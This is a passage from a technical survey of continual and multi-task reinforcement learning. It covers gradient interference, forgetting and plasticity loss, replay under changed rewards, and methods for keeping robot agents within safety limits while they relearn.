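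Giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero distorts the rewards, but the extra steps reduce sampling error. In Yu and colleagues' bound, the sampling error grows with the square of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the reward error grows only linearly. The method is therefore most useful for long tasks with few labelled steps and many unlabelled ones. Weighting the unlabelled steps by conservative data sharing reduces the distortion.

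### Tasks that compete for the same network

Tasks that share a network can interfere with each other even when each task has perfect data. The gradient for a task is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves that task fastest. If the gradients of two tasks point in opposing directions, training on one undoes some of the progress on the other.

Adding the gradients of two tasks can produce an update that makes one of them worse. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradient is $(4, 0)$ for task A and $(-1, 1)$ for task B. A small step along their sum, $(3, 1)$, changes each task's performance in proportion to the sum's dot product with that task's gradient, which is 12 for A and −2 for B, so B gets worse. PCGrad, a 2020 method that *T3S* (2026) summarizes, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The gradients become $(2, 2)$ and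 $(0, 1)$. Their sum, $(2, 3)$, has a dot product of 8 with A's original gradient and 1 with B's, so both tasks improve.

Task A dominated partly because its gradient was longer. Differences in reward scale often make one task's gradient longer than another's. Many multi-task agents use an actor-critic method, which trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). Suppose the critic's predictions are 10% off in two tasks, one with values near 1,200 and the other near 10. The errors are 120 and 1, so with the usual squared-error loss the first task's gradient is about 120 times as long.

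In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) divided each task's rewards by the highest return so far and trained the critic to classify values into ranges instead of predicting a number. They also found fewer gradient conflicts in larger networks, and suggested that methods such as PCGrad may be unnecessary above a certain network size. *DaCe-DT* (2026) describes gradient interference as unsolved in offline training. For language models, *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that tasks interfere much less in reinforcement learning than in training on example answers.

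Most of the conflict also occurs in the critic, according to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's benchmark runs thousands of simulated robots at once on 50 manipulation and 20 locomotion tasks. On the manipulation tasks, a plain version of PPO, a standard actor-critic method, had a success rate of 63%. Replacing the critic's estimates with the actual returns of whole episodes raised the rate to 74%. These returns make the training signal noisier, but the huge batches average out much of the noise. Methods that adjust the gradients had mixed results. One that adapts each task's weight reached 75%, but PCGrad reached only 60%.

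Massive simulation also weakens the case for relabelling old steps with new rewards. PPO gains little from relabelled steps because it is an on-policy method, which learns only from its current policy's steps. Yet on ten tasks it ran 200 million steps in about 22 minutes, while the off-policy soft actor-critic took 12 hours and succeeded less often. Old data are much more useful when each attempt takes time on a real robot, as in MT-Opt.

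### Results on Meta-World

The manipulation tasks in that benchmark come from Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) argue that recent progress on Meta-World owes more to larger networks than to specialized designs. They widened a plain network with three hidden layers until it had as many parameters as each of several specialized networks. It matched or beat them on both 10 and 50 tasks, although widening it further helped less and less. When the critic's layers were 1,024 units wide, shrinking the actor's to 200 units had little effect on performance, but shrinking the critic's instead reduced it substantially. This fits the idea that the critic is the bottleneck, since it has to represent a separate value function for every task.

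Network design may help as well as size. Joshi and colleagues trained networks with PPO on 50 tasks, and MOORE, a specialized network, scored 79%, compared with 63% for the plain one. Giving the plain network a separate output for each task raised its score to 74%, closing most of the gap.

Older comparisons are less reliable, because Meta-World's maintainers at some point replaced its reward functions without documenting the change. In the original version, the reward for picking up and placing an object rose to about 1,200 per step. In the new version it stops at 10, and the scales are similar across tasks. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran several methods with both sets of rewards. These are the success rates on ten tasks:

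| Method | In an earlier published comparison | Original rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

When all three methods are trained with the new rewards, Soft Modularization scores slightly higher than the other two. The rerun of PaCo leaves out some of its training tricks, which may explain its lower score. In the published comparison, Soft Modularization scored far lower than the others, but its score came from the original rewards and theirs from the new ones. The robot and its tasks were the same throughout, so how designers write the reward can matter more than which method they choose.

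However, Meta-World changes more than the reward between tasks. Joshi and colleagues point out that some entries of the observation mean different things in different tasks. Some of the interference may therefore come from conflicting dynamics, as in Continual World, and there might be less interference between tasks that differ only in reward.

### Rewards outside the training set

A new reward has no label, so the agent must find an existing label that fits or keep training. Nauman and colleagues tested the first option with a simulated hand that had learned to manipulate 85 shapes. They froze the network and used about 300 steps to pick the best of its learned labels, called task vectors, for each of 29 new shapes. The hand succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the test changed the objects as well as the reward.

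Training on many tasks also helps a network learn new ones. Kalashnikov and colleagues added two tasks to MT-Opt, lifting a cloth and covering an object with it. After less than a day of data collection, a network that also trained on the twelve earlier tasks succeeded in 70% of attempts at lifting and 44% at covering, compared with 33% and 5% for a network trained on the new tasks alone. Newer systems train on far more tasks. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt, which trains one world model on hundreds of tasks and identifies them by instructions in ordinary language.

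Seth and colleagues found that more tasks are not always better when training continues for a long time. They trained agents on ten sets of tasks in sequence in Banyan, their grid world with fixed rules for combining objects. Each set combined $n$ wall layouts with $n$ recipe structures. More variety did reduce the drop in performance at each switch, and at the highest levels of variety agents started a new set performing about as well as they had at the end of the last.

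After that, however, the most broadly trained agents hardly improved. With $n = 256$, success at the end of each set was 79% on the third set and 81% on the tenth, whereas with $n = 16$ it rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. Yet the $n = 256$ agents' success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% while they trained on the other nine. That set was just as large, so 65,536 combinations were not simply too many for the network. The agents kept getting better at what all the sets had in common, without learning the details of the newest one.

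Larger networks, a transformer and replaying old data did not remove the effect. It also appeared in Kinetix, a physics simulation where every task has the same goal and only the scene changes. Most of these experiments used three runs per setting, and none changed only the reward.

The result seems to conflict with the network-size study by McLean and colleagues, in which large networks had many inactive neurons after training on 10 tasks but almost none after 50. Inactive neurons are a sign of plasticity loss, a declining ability to learn, so training on more tasks appeared to preserve that ability. But McLean and colleagues did not then train their networks on new tasks. Seth and colleagues did, and a method designed to prevent plasticity loss did not help their agents. A network whose neurons all remain active may therefore still be slow to learn what is particular to a new task.

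## Learning one reward after another with a neural network

If the rewards arrive one after another, the agent cannot train on all of them together, so the network has to learn each new reward with weights already adjusted for the earlier ones.

An agent that stores its values in a table can correct one without changing the others. A network computes all its values from shared weights, so correcting one value also changes others. When the reward changes, the agent needs to respond to the same observation with a different action. The critic still predicts returns under the old reward, so its estimates for the actor's actions are wrong. The replay buffer is full of outdated rewards, and the agent has usually reduced its exploration by then.

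In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues show how two rewards can conflict, using a simulated pendulum. One task rewards the agent for holding the pendulum at +90 degrees and the other for holding it at −90 degrees, with the same physics in both. They trained on each task three times, switching every 20,000 steps. An agent with one network and one replay buffer for both tasks learned to hold the pendulum at 0 degrees, which is halfway between the targets and does poorly on both tasks.

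### Four failures and their measures

Slow re-adaptation is the simplest failure to measure. Experimenters count the steps until the agent reaches a set score, or average its score over the training period.

Catastrophic forgetting concerns the old tasks. If $p_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$, Pan and colleagues define the forgetting of task $i$ after $N$ tasks as

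$$FG_i = \max(p_{i,i} - p_{N,i},\ 0)$$

An agent that scored 0.9 on a task right after learning it and 0.3 at the end has a forgetting score of 0.6. A test at the end can miss a temporary loss, such as the "stability gap" described by Meinert and colleagues, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during a transition and later recovers.

Plasticity loss and negative transfer both make a trained network learn a new task worse than an untrained network would. Plasticity loss affects any new task, and researchers take inactive neurons and nearly redundant features as signs of it. Negative transfer depends on which task the network learned before. The usual measure of negative transfer is the trained agent's score on the new task minus the score of an agent that learned the task from scratch.

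Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, found a case that plasticity loss does not explain well. They trained a simulated robot arm on three Meta-World tasks in a row, for 3 million steps each: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object past a wall and closing a window. Agents that started from scratch learned the second and third tasks easily, but agents trained first on sweeping failed completely at pushing. Some internal signs pointed to plasticity loss and others did not, and four methods designed to prevent it left the success rate far below that of a fresh network. The same network then did much better at closing the window, so it had not simply lost the ability to learn.

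In 780 further runs with pairs of tasks, the damage varied with the tasks, their order and the learning algorithm. It was generally greater with PPO than with soft actor-critic. These tasks involve different objects, so the results do not show how often changing only the reward causes negative transfer.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change weights that mattered for an earlier task. After task A, the agent stores its weights $\theta^*_A$ and estimates the importance $F_i$ of each one. $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's outputs with respect to weight $i$, so it is large if a small change in that weight would alter the outputs a lot. During task B, the agent minimizes

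$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the ordinary loss for task B and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unimportant weights can move freely, and the hope is that they suffice for the new task.

This works badly if the same weight has to take two different values. Suppose a single weight $w$ stores the left exit's payoff in the corridor, which was 4 in task A and is 1 in task B. With a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ for task B, and $x = \lambda F$, the best compromise is

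$$w = \frac{1 + 4x}{1 + x}$$

At $x = 1$ the agent settles on 2.5, which is wrong in both tasks. From cell 3, going left is better whenever the payoff is above 2, so the agent walks left there for any $x$ above 0.5 as long as the penalty remains. The weight is important because it encodes the reward, so the penalty limits changes to the only number that should change.

Kessler and colleagues found the same problem in an image classifier. Each picture contained two digits, and the network had to name the upper left digit in the first task and the lower right in the second. With a single output layer, it forgot the first task almost completely despite the elastic weight consolidation penalty. In Ahn and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, the penalty made little difference to forgetting on a sequence of tasks chosen for their strong negative transfer. Forgetting in soft actor-critic was 0.51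 with the penalty and 0.50 without it.

### Separate outputs and stored changes

Kessler and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving each task its own output layer, or head. In their method, OWL, all tasks share the earlier layers, which extract features from the observation. Training on a new task goes as follows:

1. The agent adds a new head and trains it together with the shared layers, with a penalty on changing shared weights that mattered earlier.
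2. At the end of the task, it updates the penalty.
3. It empties the replay buffer before the next task starts.

Elastic weight consolidation is more useful here because the shared layers do not have to encode the reward. During testing, nobody tells the agent which task it faces. At each step it draws a head at random according to a set of weights, acts, and compares the head's value prediction with the reward and the next prediction. The smaller the error, the more it raises that head's weight.

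On the pendulum, OWL reached nearly the right angle in both tasks. Kessler and colleagues also trained it on five mazes whose dynamics differed because the position of a wall and its gap varied. Ordinary replay scored 0.01 out of 1. OWL scored 0.85 when given the task's identity, 0.59 when it had to choose a head itself, and 0.45 when given the task's identity but trained without the penalty. An agent with a separate head and replay buffer for each task scored 0.99, but it had to store all the data. The advantage of choosing heads by prediction error is uncertain. Choosing this way did better than choosing at random on these mazes, with a p-value of 0.06, but there was no significant difference on a second set of tasks.

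A less costly alternative to a separate network per task is to store only what each task changed. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the actor's weights from the first task as a base, $\theta_{base}$, and build the weights for task $k$ as

$$\theta_k = \theta_{base} + \sum_{j<k} \alpha_j v_j + v_k$$

Each $v_j$ is a "knowledge vector", the change learned for an earlier task. The agent learns the new change $v_k$, which starts at zero, and the proportions $\alpha_j$, which are positive and add up to 1. One stored vector is all zeros, so the agent can ignore the earlier tasks by giving that vector nearly all the weight. When it has too many vectors, it replaces the two that point in the most similar directions with their average. It also starts each task with a new critic, a common practice that discards outdated values.

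Hu and colleagues compared the method with eight others and a from-scratch baseline on robot-arm tasks and variants of two Atari games, with ten runs each. The method averaged 0.750, compared with 0.720 for the best competitor and 0.703 for continuing to train and saving a copy of the policy after every task. Most of the benefit therefore came from saving policies. When the final policy alone had to do all the tasks, the method scored 0.397 and ordinary continued training scored 0.373. On the robot-arm tasks, training on earlier tasks did not speed up learning. None of the three task sequences changed only the reward. The game variants, for example, altered the traffic or the paths of falling bombs.

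### Outdated rewards in the replay buffer

Replay is a standard defence against forgetting because it keeps training the network on old data. When the reward changes, some of the rewards recorded in that data become wrong. Suppose the corridor agent's buffer is full of data from task A when the task switches to B, and new data has since replaced a fraction $f$ of it. If the agent reaches the left exit as often as before, its average recorded reward there is $4 - 3f$, which falls below 2 only when $f$ exceeds two thirds. An agent with a buffer of 1,000 steps therefore needs about 670 new steps before it goes right from cell 3, and one with a buffer of 50,000 steps needs over 33,000.

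Denker and Gepperth, in *Reward-Incremental Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off with a simulated robot that approaches coloured cubes. In the first task, the robot should approach a red cube without touching it. The second task uses a blue cube, and in the third the robot should push the red one. Each task lasts 5,000 steps. The table gives the average reward under both rules for the red cube after the third task, over three runs:

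| Buffer size in steps | New rule (best score about 18) | Old rule (best score about 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.1 | −1.4 |
| 5,000 | 17.3 | −1.2 |
| 15,000 | 12.9 | 3.0 |
| 50,000 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

A successful push earns 10 points, so with the largest buffer the robot scored about what it would get for approaching the cube without touching it. It scored this low even though Denker and Gepperth made it explore more by raising the share of random actions to 80% at every switch. The share took 4,000 of the 5,000 steps to fall back to 20%. They also propose a method that replaces the buffer with generated data, and report that it adapts quickly. But in every row of their table, the rewards for this method are identical to those for ordinary replay with the three smaller buffers. This looks like a mistake, so the comparison cannot support their claim.

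If the agent knows the new reward function, it can remove the conflict by relabelling the recorded steps, as in multi-task training. In the pendulum tasks, each recorded step contains the angle and speed, so the agent can recompute that step's reward for the new target. A large buffer then becomes an advantage again.

The cubes are a harder case because Denker and Gepperth made the red cube pushable by changing its mass. A recorded collision with the heavy cube therefore has the wrong outcome for the light one, whatever its reward label. An agent that has to discover the new reward by trial also has no correct labels to assign to old steps. It can empty the buffer, as OWL does, or discard only the old steps near new ones, as in the local forgetting used with world models.

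### Starting again and copying the result

The most direct remedy for negative transfer is to start each task with a new network. On its own, this would erase all earlier skills, so Ahn and colleagues use two policies. A temporary actor and critic learn the new task from random weights. A permanent actor then learns to imitate the temporary one, without acting in the environment itself. The loss for the permanent policy $\pi$ is

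$$\sum_{s \in D} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{new}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \sum_{(s,k) \in M} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

KL is the relative entropy between the policies' action probabilities. $D$ contains states that the temporary actor visited in the new task. $M$ is a small memory of states from each earlier task $k$ and the action probabilities that task's expert gave for them. After this distillation, the agent adds a few examples from the new task to $M$ and resets the temporary networks.

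The stored examples contain no rewards, so a later change of reward cannot make them misleading about the task they came from. On the sequence with strong negative transfer, the results over ten runs were:

| Method | Transfer, soft actor-critic | Forgetting, soft actor-critic | Transfer, PPO | Forgetting, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.62 | 0.33 |
| Continued training with imitation of old experts | −0.51 | 0.01 | −0.61 | 0.04 |
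| Reset and distil | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The middle row shows that an agent can remember nearly everything it learned and still be bad at learning anything new. On a sequence with little negative transfer, the last two methods did about equally well.

A complete reset also loses any head start on the next task, even if only the reward has changed. Ahn and colleagues tried feeding features from the permanent network into the temporary one, but the arm then struggled with the pushing task again. Another problem arises when two tasks look identical but call for different actions, because the permanent policy cannot imitate both experts unless it also receives a task label. In the corridor, for example, the expert for task A goes left from cell 3 and the expert for task B goes right.

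### A slow estimate with a fast correction

Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split the value function into a permanent part, which changes slowly, and a transient part, which corrects it for the current task:

$$V(s) = V^{P}(s) + V^{T}(s)$$

They take the idea from a theory that the brain has one system for slow, general learning and another for quick, specific learning. At each step, the agent computes the usual prediction error from the combined value,

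$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and uses it to adjust only the transient part. At the end of the task, the permanent part takes a small step towards the combined value in every state the agent visited. The agent then resets the transient part to zero. It needs to know when the task ends, but not which task comes next.

When values are stored in a table and tasks are drawn at random, the permanent part provably converges to the average value across tasks. In the corridor, the policy that always walks left is worth 3.24 from cell 3 in task A and 0.81 in task B, so with equally frequent tasks the permanent value approaches 2.03. After a switch from A to B, the agent's first estimate is too high by 1.22, whereas an ordinary learner that had fully adapted to task A would be too high by 2.43. The average is the starting point with the smallest expected squared error, but it helps much less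 if one task lasts for years and never returns.

Anand and Precup's first version used the same features for both parts. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) gives each part its own. They tested this in a chain of seven states with a rewarding exit at each end, much like the corridor. The exit rewards changed every 50 episodes, and one action in ten moved the agent the wrong way. With separate features, the agent readjusted within five episodes of each switch. Ordinary Q-learning took longer to correct its old values, and Q-learning with a full reset did worst. Only the reward changed in this test, but the setup favoured the method. The transient part used a single feature that the designers had tied to the location of the reward, so the agent had only one number to correct.

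For larger problems, a neural network supplies the permanent values, and the transient part is a table that the agent looks up by hashing. The agent breaks an observation into tokens, such as a tree at a certain position, and computes short codes from them that determine where to look in the table. The more tokens two observations share, the more likely they are to get the same code, so a correction affects similar situations but not the others.

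Anand and Precup tested their agent on a task with five states, which it saw as photographs. The correct actions changed every 100,000 steps without notice. The agent recovered much faster than a standard network. Adding elastic weight consolidation to the standard network made no difference, nor did continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitializing the least useful neurons. In a separate test, the agent adapted faster than networks that were told of the change and reset their last layer or all their layers. However, the correct action also moved the agent to the next state, so changing the correct actions changed the dynamics as well as the reward.

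*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* extends the idea from two speeds to many. The agent keeps a chain of copies of the weights that compute its successor features. The first copy learns from experience, and every copy also drifts towards its neighbours:

$$\psi_k \leftarrow \psi_k + \eta_k \big[ g_{k-1}(\psi_{k-1} - \psi_k) + g_k(\psi_{k+1} - \psi_k) \big]$$

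Here $\psi_k$ stands for the weights of copy $k$, $\eta_k$ for its speed and $g_k$ for the strength of its link to the next copy. Later copies change more slowly, so they preserve older knowledge and gradually pull the first copy back towards it.

The paper tests this mainly on simulated robots whose body mass drifts during training. Methods that stabilize the weights, including elastic weight consolidation, did better than methods that reset parts of the network. Chains of six or nine copies did better than chains of three. In these tests, the dynamics changed gradually and the reward stayed the same. In a second environment, the rewards of two boxes swap, but the floor's slipperiness drifts at the same time. The resetting method there also reinitialized its last layer only once, halfway through training, so the comparison provides little evidence about resetting at every switch.

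### Learning from each step as it comes

A streaming agent avoids outdated rewards by having no replay buffer. It updates its networks after every step and then discards the step. The danger is that one surprising reward can change the weights too much, and a reward switch produces many surprises. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* tests a method that limits each update. The update is $\alpha \delta z$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\delta$ the prediction error and $z$ a fading record of which weights contributed to recent predictions. The agent reduces the step size when necessary to

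$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{\kappa\, \max(|\delta|, 1)\, \|z\|_1}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $z$. The changes to all the weights then add up to at most $1/\kappa$ in size, however wrong the prediction was.

The experiments began with a four-legged robot that had already learned in simulation to walk to a goal. After 500,000 steps of the familiar task, the experimenters moved the area where goals appeared by 3 metres, jammed a leg or made the floor slippery, and let the robot learn for another 1.5 million steps. Only the first of these leaves the dynamics alone. The table gives the highest success rate during that time, averaged over five runs:

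| Learner | Goals moved | Leg jammed | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PPO, learning from batches | 6% | 41% | 0% |
| Streaming, Adam (a standard optimizer) | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Streaming, limited updates | 81% | 94% | 42% |
| Streaming, adaptive limited updates and layer normalization | 85% | 86% | 68% |

Layer normalization rescales the activity within each layer, which helps prevent plasticity loss. The version in the last row had the highest peak success after the goals moved, but it averaged only 44% over the whole period. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a new goal peaked at 78% and then fell back to about 20%.

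The walking robot received the goal's coordinates as input, so it did not have to discover that its task had changed. It only had to extend a known skill to positions outside its training range, which is easier than learning that a familiar observation now means the opposite. The experiments did not test whether the robot could still reach the old goals.

### Should an agent remember its old tasks?

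That omission reflects a disagreement about the aim. Pan and colleagues note that research called "lifelong" mostly emphasizes fast adaptation, while research called "continual" emphasizes not forgetting. They count both as goals in their survey.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many agents should never stop learning after deployment. Their argument applies to agents that still receive a reward signal and act in a world too complex for them to master. In that setting, a fixed policy wastes information that could improve it. One of their four reasons to keep learning is that changes in priorities, regulations or safety constraints can change an agent's goals even when the dynamics stay the same. They accept that a fixed policy is enough for a solved problem such as checkers.

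Behdin and colleagues' main examples are commercial. Cursor, a code editor, retrains its suggestion model on users' responses in cycles of one and a half to two hours. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The ride company Lyft reported more than $30 million in extra yearly revenue from a matching system that learns as it operates. These cases show that learning after deployment can improve results, but Behdin and colleagues judge that changing goals were not the main challenge in either. The cases also don't show whether the systems kept old skills.

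Meinert and colleagues want an agent to do both, within fixed limits on memory and computing. They point out that without such limits, an agent can appear stable simply because it has stopped learning, replays everything it has ever seen or keeps a separate model for each task. The last two are still sensible if there are only a few tasks. For example, a taxi company with three daily traffic patterns could keep a separate policy for each.

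Retaining what a network learned about an old task is worth the resources it takes if the task is likely to return and relearning it would be slow or harmful. The choice is easier when only the reward changes, because an agent that plans with a model of the dynamics needs to store only a reward function for each old task.

A forgetting score is meaningful only once someone has decided which earlier rewards still count, because a new reward is sometimes meant to replace an old one. After the red cube's rule changed, the robots with small buffers scored below zero on the old rule, which is forgetting by the usual formula. If the new rule has replaced the old one, those robots did what their designer wanted.

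## Staying within safety limits while relearning

A designer who changes a robot's reward usually wants the robot to keep its precautions. For example, a robot that is now allowed to push the red cube should still not knock over the lamp beside it. Designers can specify such precautions separately from the reward, so that they stay in place when the reward changes, but the robot may still violate them while it relearns.

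### A limit beside the reward

A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost and a limit to the usual model. The cost function $C(s,a)$ counts harmful events, and $b$ is the largest expected discounted total that the designer accepts. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect the limit:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} C(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a) \le b$$

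Suppose a vase stands at the corridor's left exit, and leaving that way breaks it, at a cost of 1. The limit on expected discounted cost is 0.2. The agent's options from cell 3 formed a triangle of pairs $(x, y)$, the discounted weights on the left and right exits, and the limit rules out every point with $x$ above 0.2. In task A, the best remaining point is (0.2, 0.61), with a return of 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.61 = 2.02. To reach it, the agent has to go left in about one episode in four, so the best policy under a limit can be random. In task B, the agent always goes right anyway, so the limit makes no difference.

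This kind of limit applies to an average, so it permits some broken vases. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) uses a stricter measure. It sets a threshold for each step and adds up only the amounts above it, so a harmless step cannot make up for a harmful one. With a threshold of 0.2, one step with a cost of 1 followed by four with a cost of 0 gives an average of exactly 0.2, but a step-wise violation of 0.8.

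### What stays safe under a new reward

The reward appears in the objective above but not in the limit. Changing only the reward therefore leaves the set of permitted policies the same, though the best policy in that set may change.

The same holds for states. Xiong and colleagues call a state unsafe if its cost exceeds the threshold, and then work backwards from the end of the episode to find the states from which the agent may be unable to avoid an unsafe one. If $U_h$ is the set of states to avoid at step $h$, then

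$$U_h = U_{h+1} \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ can lead to a state in } U_{h+1} \,\}$$

Suppose the corridor has a pit in place of the left exit, and cells 1 and 2 are icy, so any step there can slide the robot one cell to the left. Cell 1 belongs on the list of unsafe cells because every action there can end in the pit, and cell 2 belongs on it because every action there can end in cell 1. Cell 3 is dry, so the robot can still step right. A filter that blocks the step left from cell 3 keeps the robot out of the pit, even if the next designer puts a reward of 1,000 in cell 2.

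The main safety advantage of a reward-only change is that a correct safety filter stays correct. If the dynamics or the costs change as well, the filter can become wrong. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, gives the example of a car that has to increase its following distance in denser traffic to keep avoiding collisions. In a simulated motorway merge, the paper's method adjusted its safety rules to current and predicted traffic and had fewer violations than methods with fixed rules.

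### Why violations still happen

Few agents have a correct filter. Most rely on safety estimates learned from data, and a new reward can lead them to states the data do not cover. Because the agent prefers actions with a high reward and a low estimated risk, it tends to pick actions whose risk is understated where the estimates are poor.

A change of reward can also restart exploration, as in the methods described earlier that then go back to mostly random actions. Suppose a robot's route runs along a ledge for ten steps, and at each step one of its four possible moves takes it over the edge. If it picks a random move 2% of the time, it falls on about 5% of its trips. If it raises that share to 80% to look for new rewards, it falls on 89% of its trips. A correct filter would prevent these falls by limiting the robot's random choices to safe moves.

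The third problem is that the penalty for unsafe behavior has to suit the reward. Many methods enforce a limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so the agent maximizes $r - \lambda C$, where $C$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. In task A of the corridor with the vase, leaving by the left exit is worth $4 - \lambda$ and leaving by the right is worth 2, so the agent always goes left when $\lambda$ is below 2. In task B, a weight of zero is enough to enforce the limit.

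Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a flower bed, which counts as one violation. The shortcut earns 1 point and the penalty weight is 2, so the robot would lose 1 point overall and goes around the bed instead. A new reward for speed then raises the gain to 5. The shortcut is now worth 5 − 2 = 3 points, and the robot takes it on every trip.

If the weight is fixed, it will go on doing so. Many methods instead adjust the weight as they learn, with a rule such as

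$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{cost} - \text{limit})\big)$$

With a limit of zero and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, each trip across the flower bed raises the weight by 0.1. The weight has to rise from 2 to 5 before the shortcut is no longer worthwhile, so the robot commits about 30 violations. It would commit more if it were slow to learn that the penalty had grown. A step size of 1 would cut the number to about three. But in a noisy environment with a limit above zero, a few unlucky trips could then push the weight so high that the robot avoided useful actions too. A designer who announces the new reward can avoid the problem by raising the weight above 5 beforehand.

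Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, show how such a weight can depend on the reward. They wanted cost to matter as much as reward, so they divided the highest reward an agent had achieved by its highest cost, which gave a fixed weight of 5. They warn that a badly chosen weight could make safety count for almost nothing or almost everything in training, although they saw neither problem in their tests.

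### A critic that predicts failures

An agent can learn a safety filter on one task and keep it for the next. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, first train a robot where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or at low speed. The robot needs only a signal $I(s)$ that is 1 when it has failed, for example by falling over. From this it learns a safety critic, which estimates the chance of a later failure:

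$$Q_{safe}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{safe}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{safe}(s',a')\big]$$

This is a Bellman equation with failures in place of rewards. On the new task, the robot draws several candidate actions and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. If every candidate exceeds the threshold, it takes the least risky one. It also adjusts its policy to propose fewer risky actions.

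The critic has to learn from dangerous situations without becoming too pessimistic. If its data include early, unskilled policies, it can rate even a careful action as dangerous, because those policies often followed it with a clumsy one. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data from policies that it already restricts.

They prove that every policy the robot tries on the new task has a discounted failure probability of at most $\epsilon$. The proof makes strong assumptions:

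- The critic's estimates are exactly right.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action the robot will meet in the new task.
- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption is the one a new reward is most likely to break. The first is also hard to satisfy, because the critic estimates the risk of an action by assuming that the robot will then behave as it did in pre-training. A robot that pursues a different reward may behave differently after the same action. Successor features have a similar limitation, since they describe only the policy they were learned for. Discounting also lowers the estimated risk of distant failures. With $\gamma_{safe} = 0.9$, a certain failure 20 steps ahead counts as a risk of only 0.12, which would pass a threshold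 of 0.2.

In simulation, a four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. With the critic, it fell in about 5% of episodes while learning, about a third as often as without it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava in only 1% of episodes. It took the long way round the pits with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed between them with a threshold of 0.2. A robot hand that had to turn a cube further than before dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but it was overcautious and turned the cube less well than an unrestricted hand.

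### Recomputing the penalty weight

The delivery robot committed 30 violations because it had to learn the right penalty weight by trial. Successor features make it possible to calculate the weight instead. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, assume that the cost, like the reward, is a weighted sum of features. The agent can then work out both the return and the cost of each stored policy in a new task, and it picks actions by

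$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \big[\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_r - \lambda\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_c\big]$$

where $w_r$ and $w_c$ are the weights for reward and cost. (The paper uses a safety score that must stay above a limit, which comes to the same thing.)

To find $\lambda$, the agent repeatedly picks the stored policy that is best at the current weight, then raises the weight if that policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. In the corridor with the vase, always walking left from cell 3 has a return of 3.24 and a cost of 0.81 in task A, and always walking right has a return of 1.62 and no cost. The weight rises from zero as long as $3.24 - 0.81\lambda$ is above 1.62, and with shrinking steps it settles at 2. This is all arithmetic, so if the delivery robot had stored one policy for the shortcut and one for the detour, and knew the new reward, it could raise its weight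 from 2 to 5 without touching the flower bed.

Feng and colleagues prove that this procedure converges if some mixture of the stored policies respects the limit. It finds the right weight for such mixtures, which may differ from the right weight for all possible policies. They also bound the agent's loss in the new task by an amount that grows with the difference between the new task and the nearest old one, in both reward and safety, and with the error in the estimated weight. However, the bound applies to reward and penalized cost combined, so by itself it does not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. In the corridor, both exits are equally good at a weight of exactly 2, and the rule does not make the agent go left one time in four. They leave a similar guarantee for random policies to future work.

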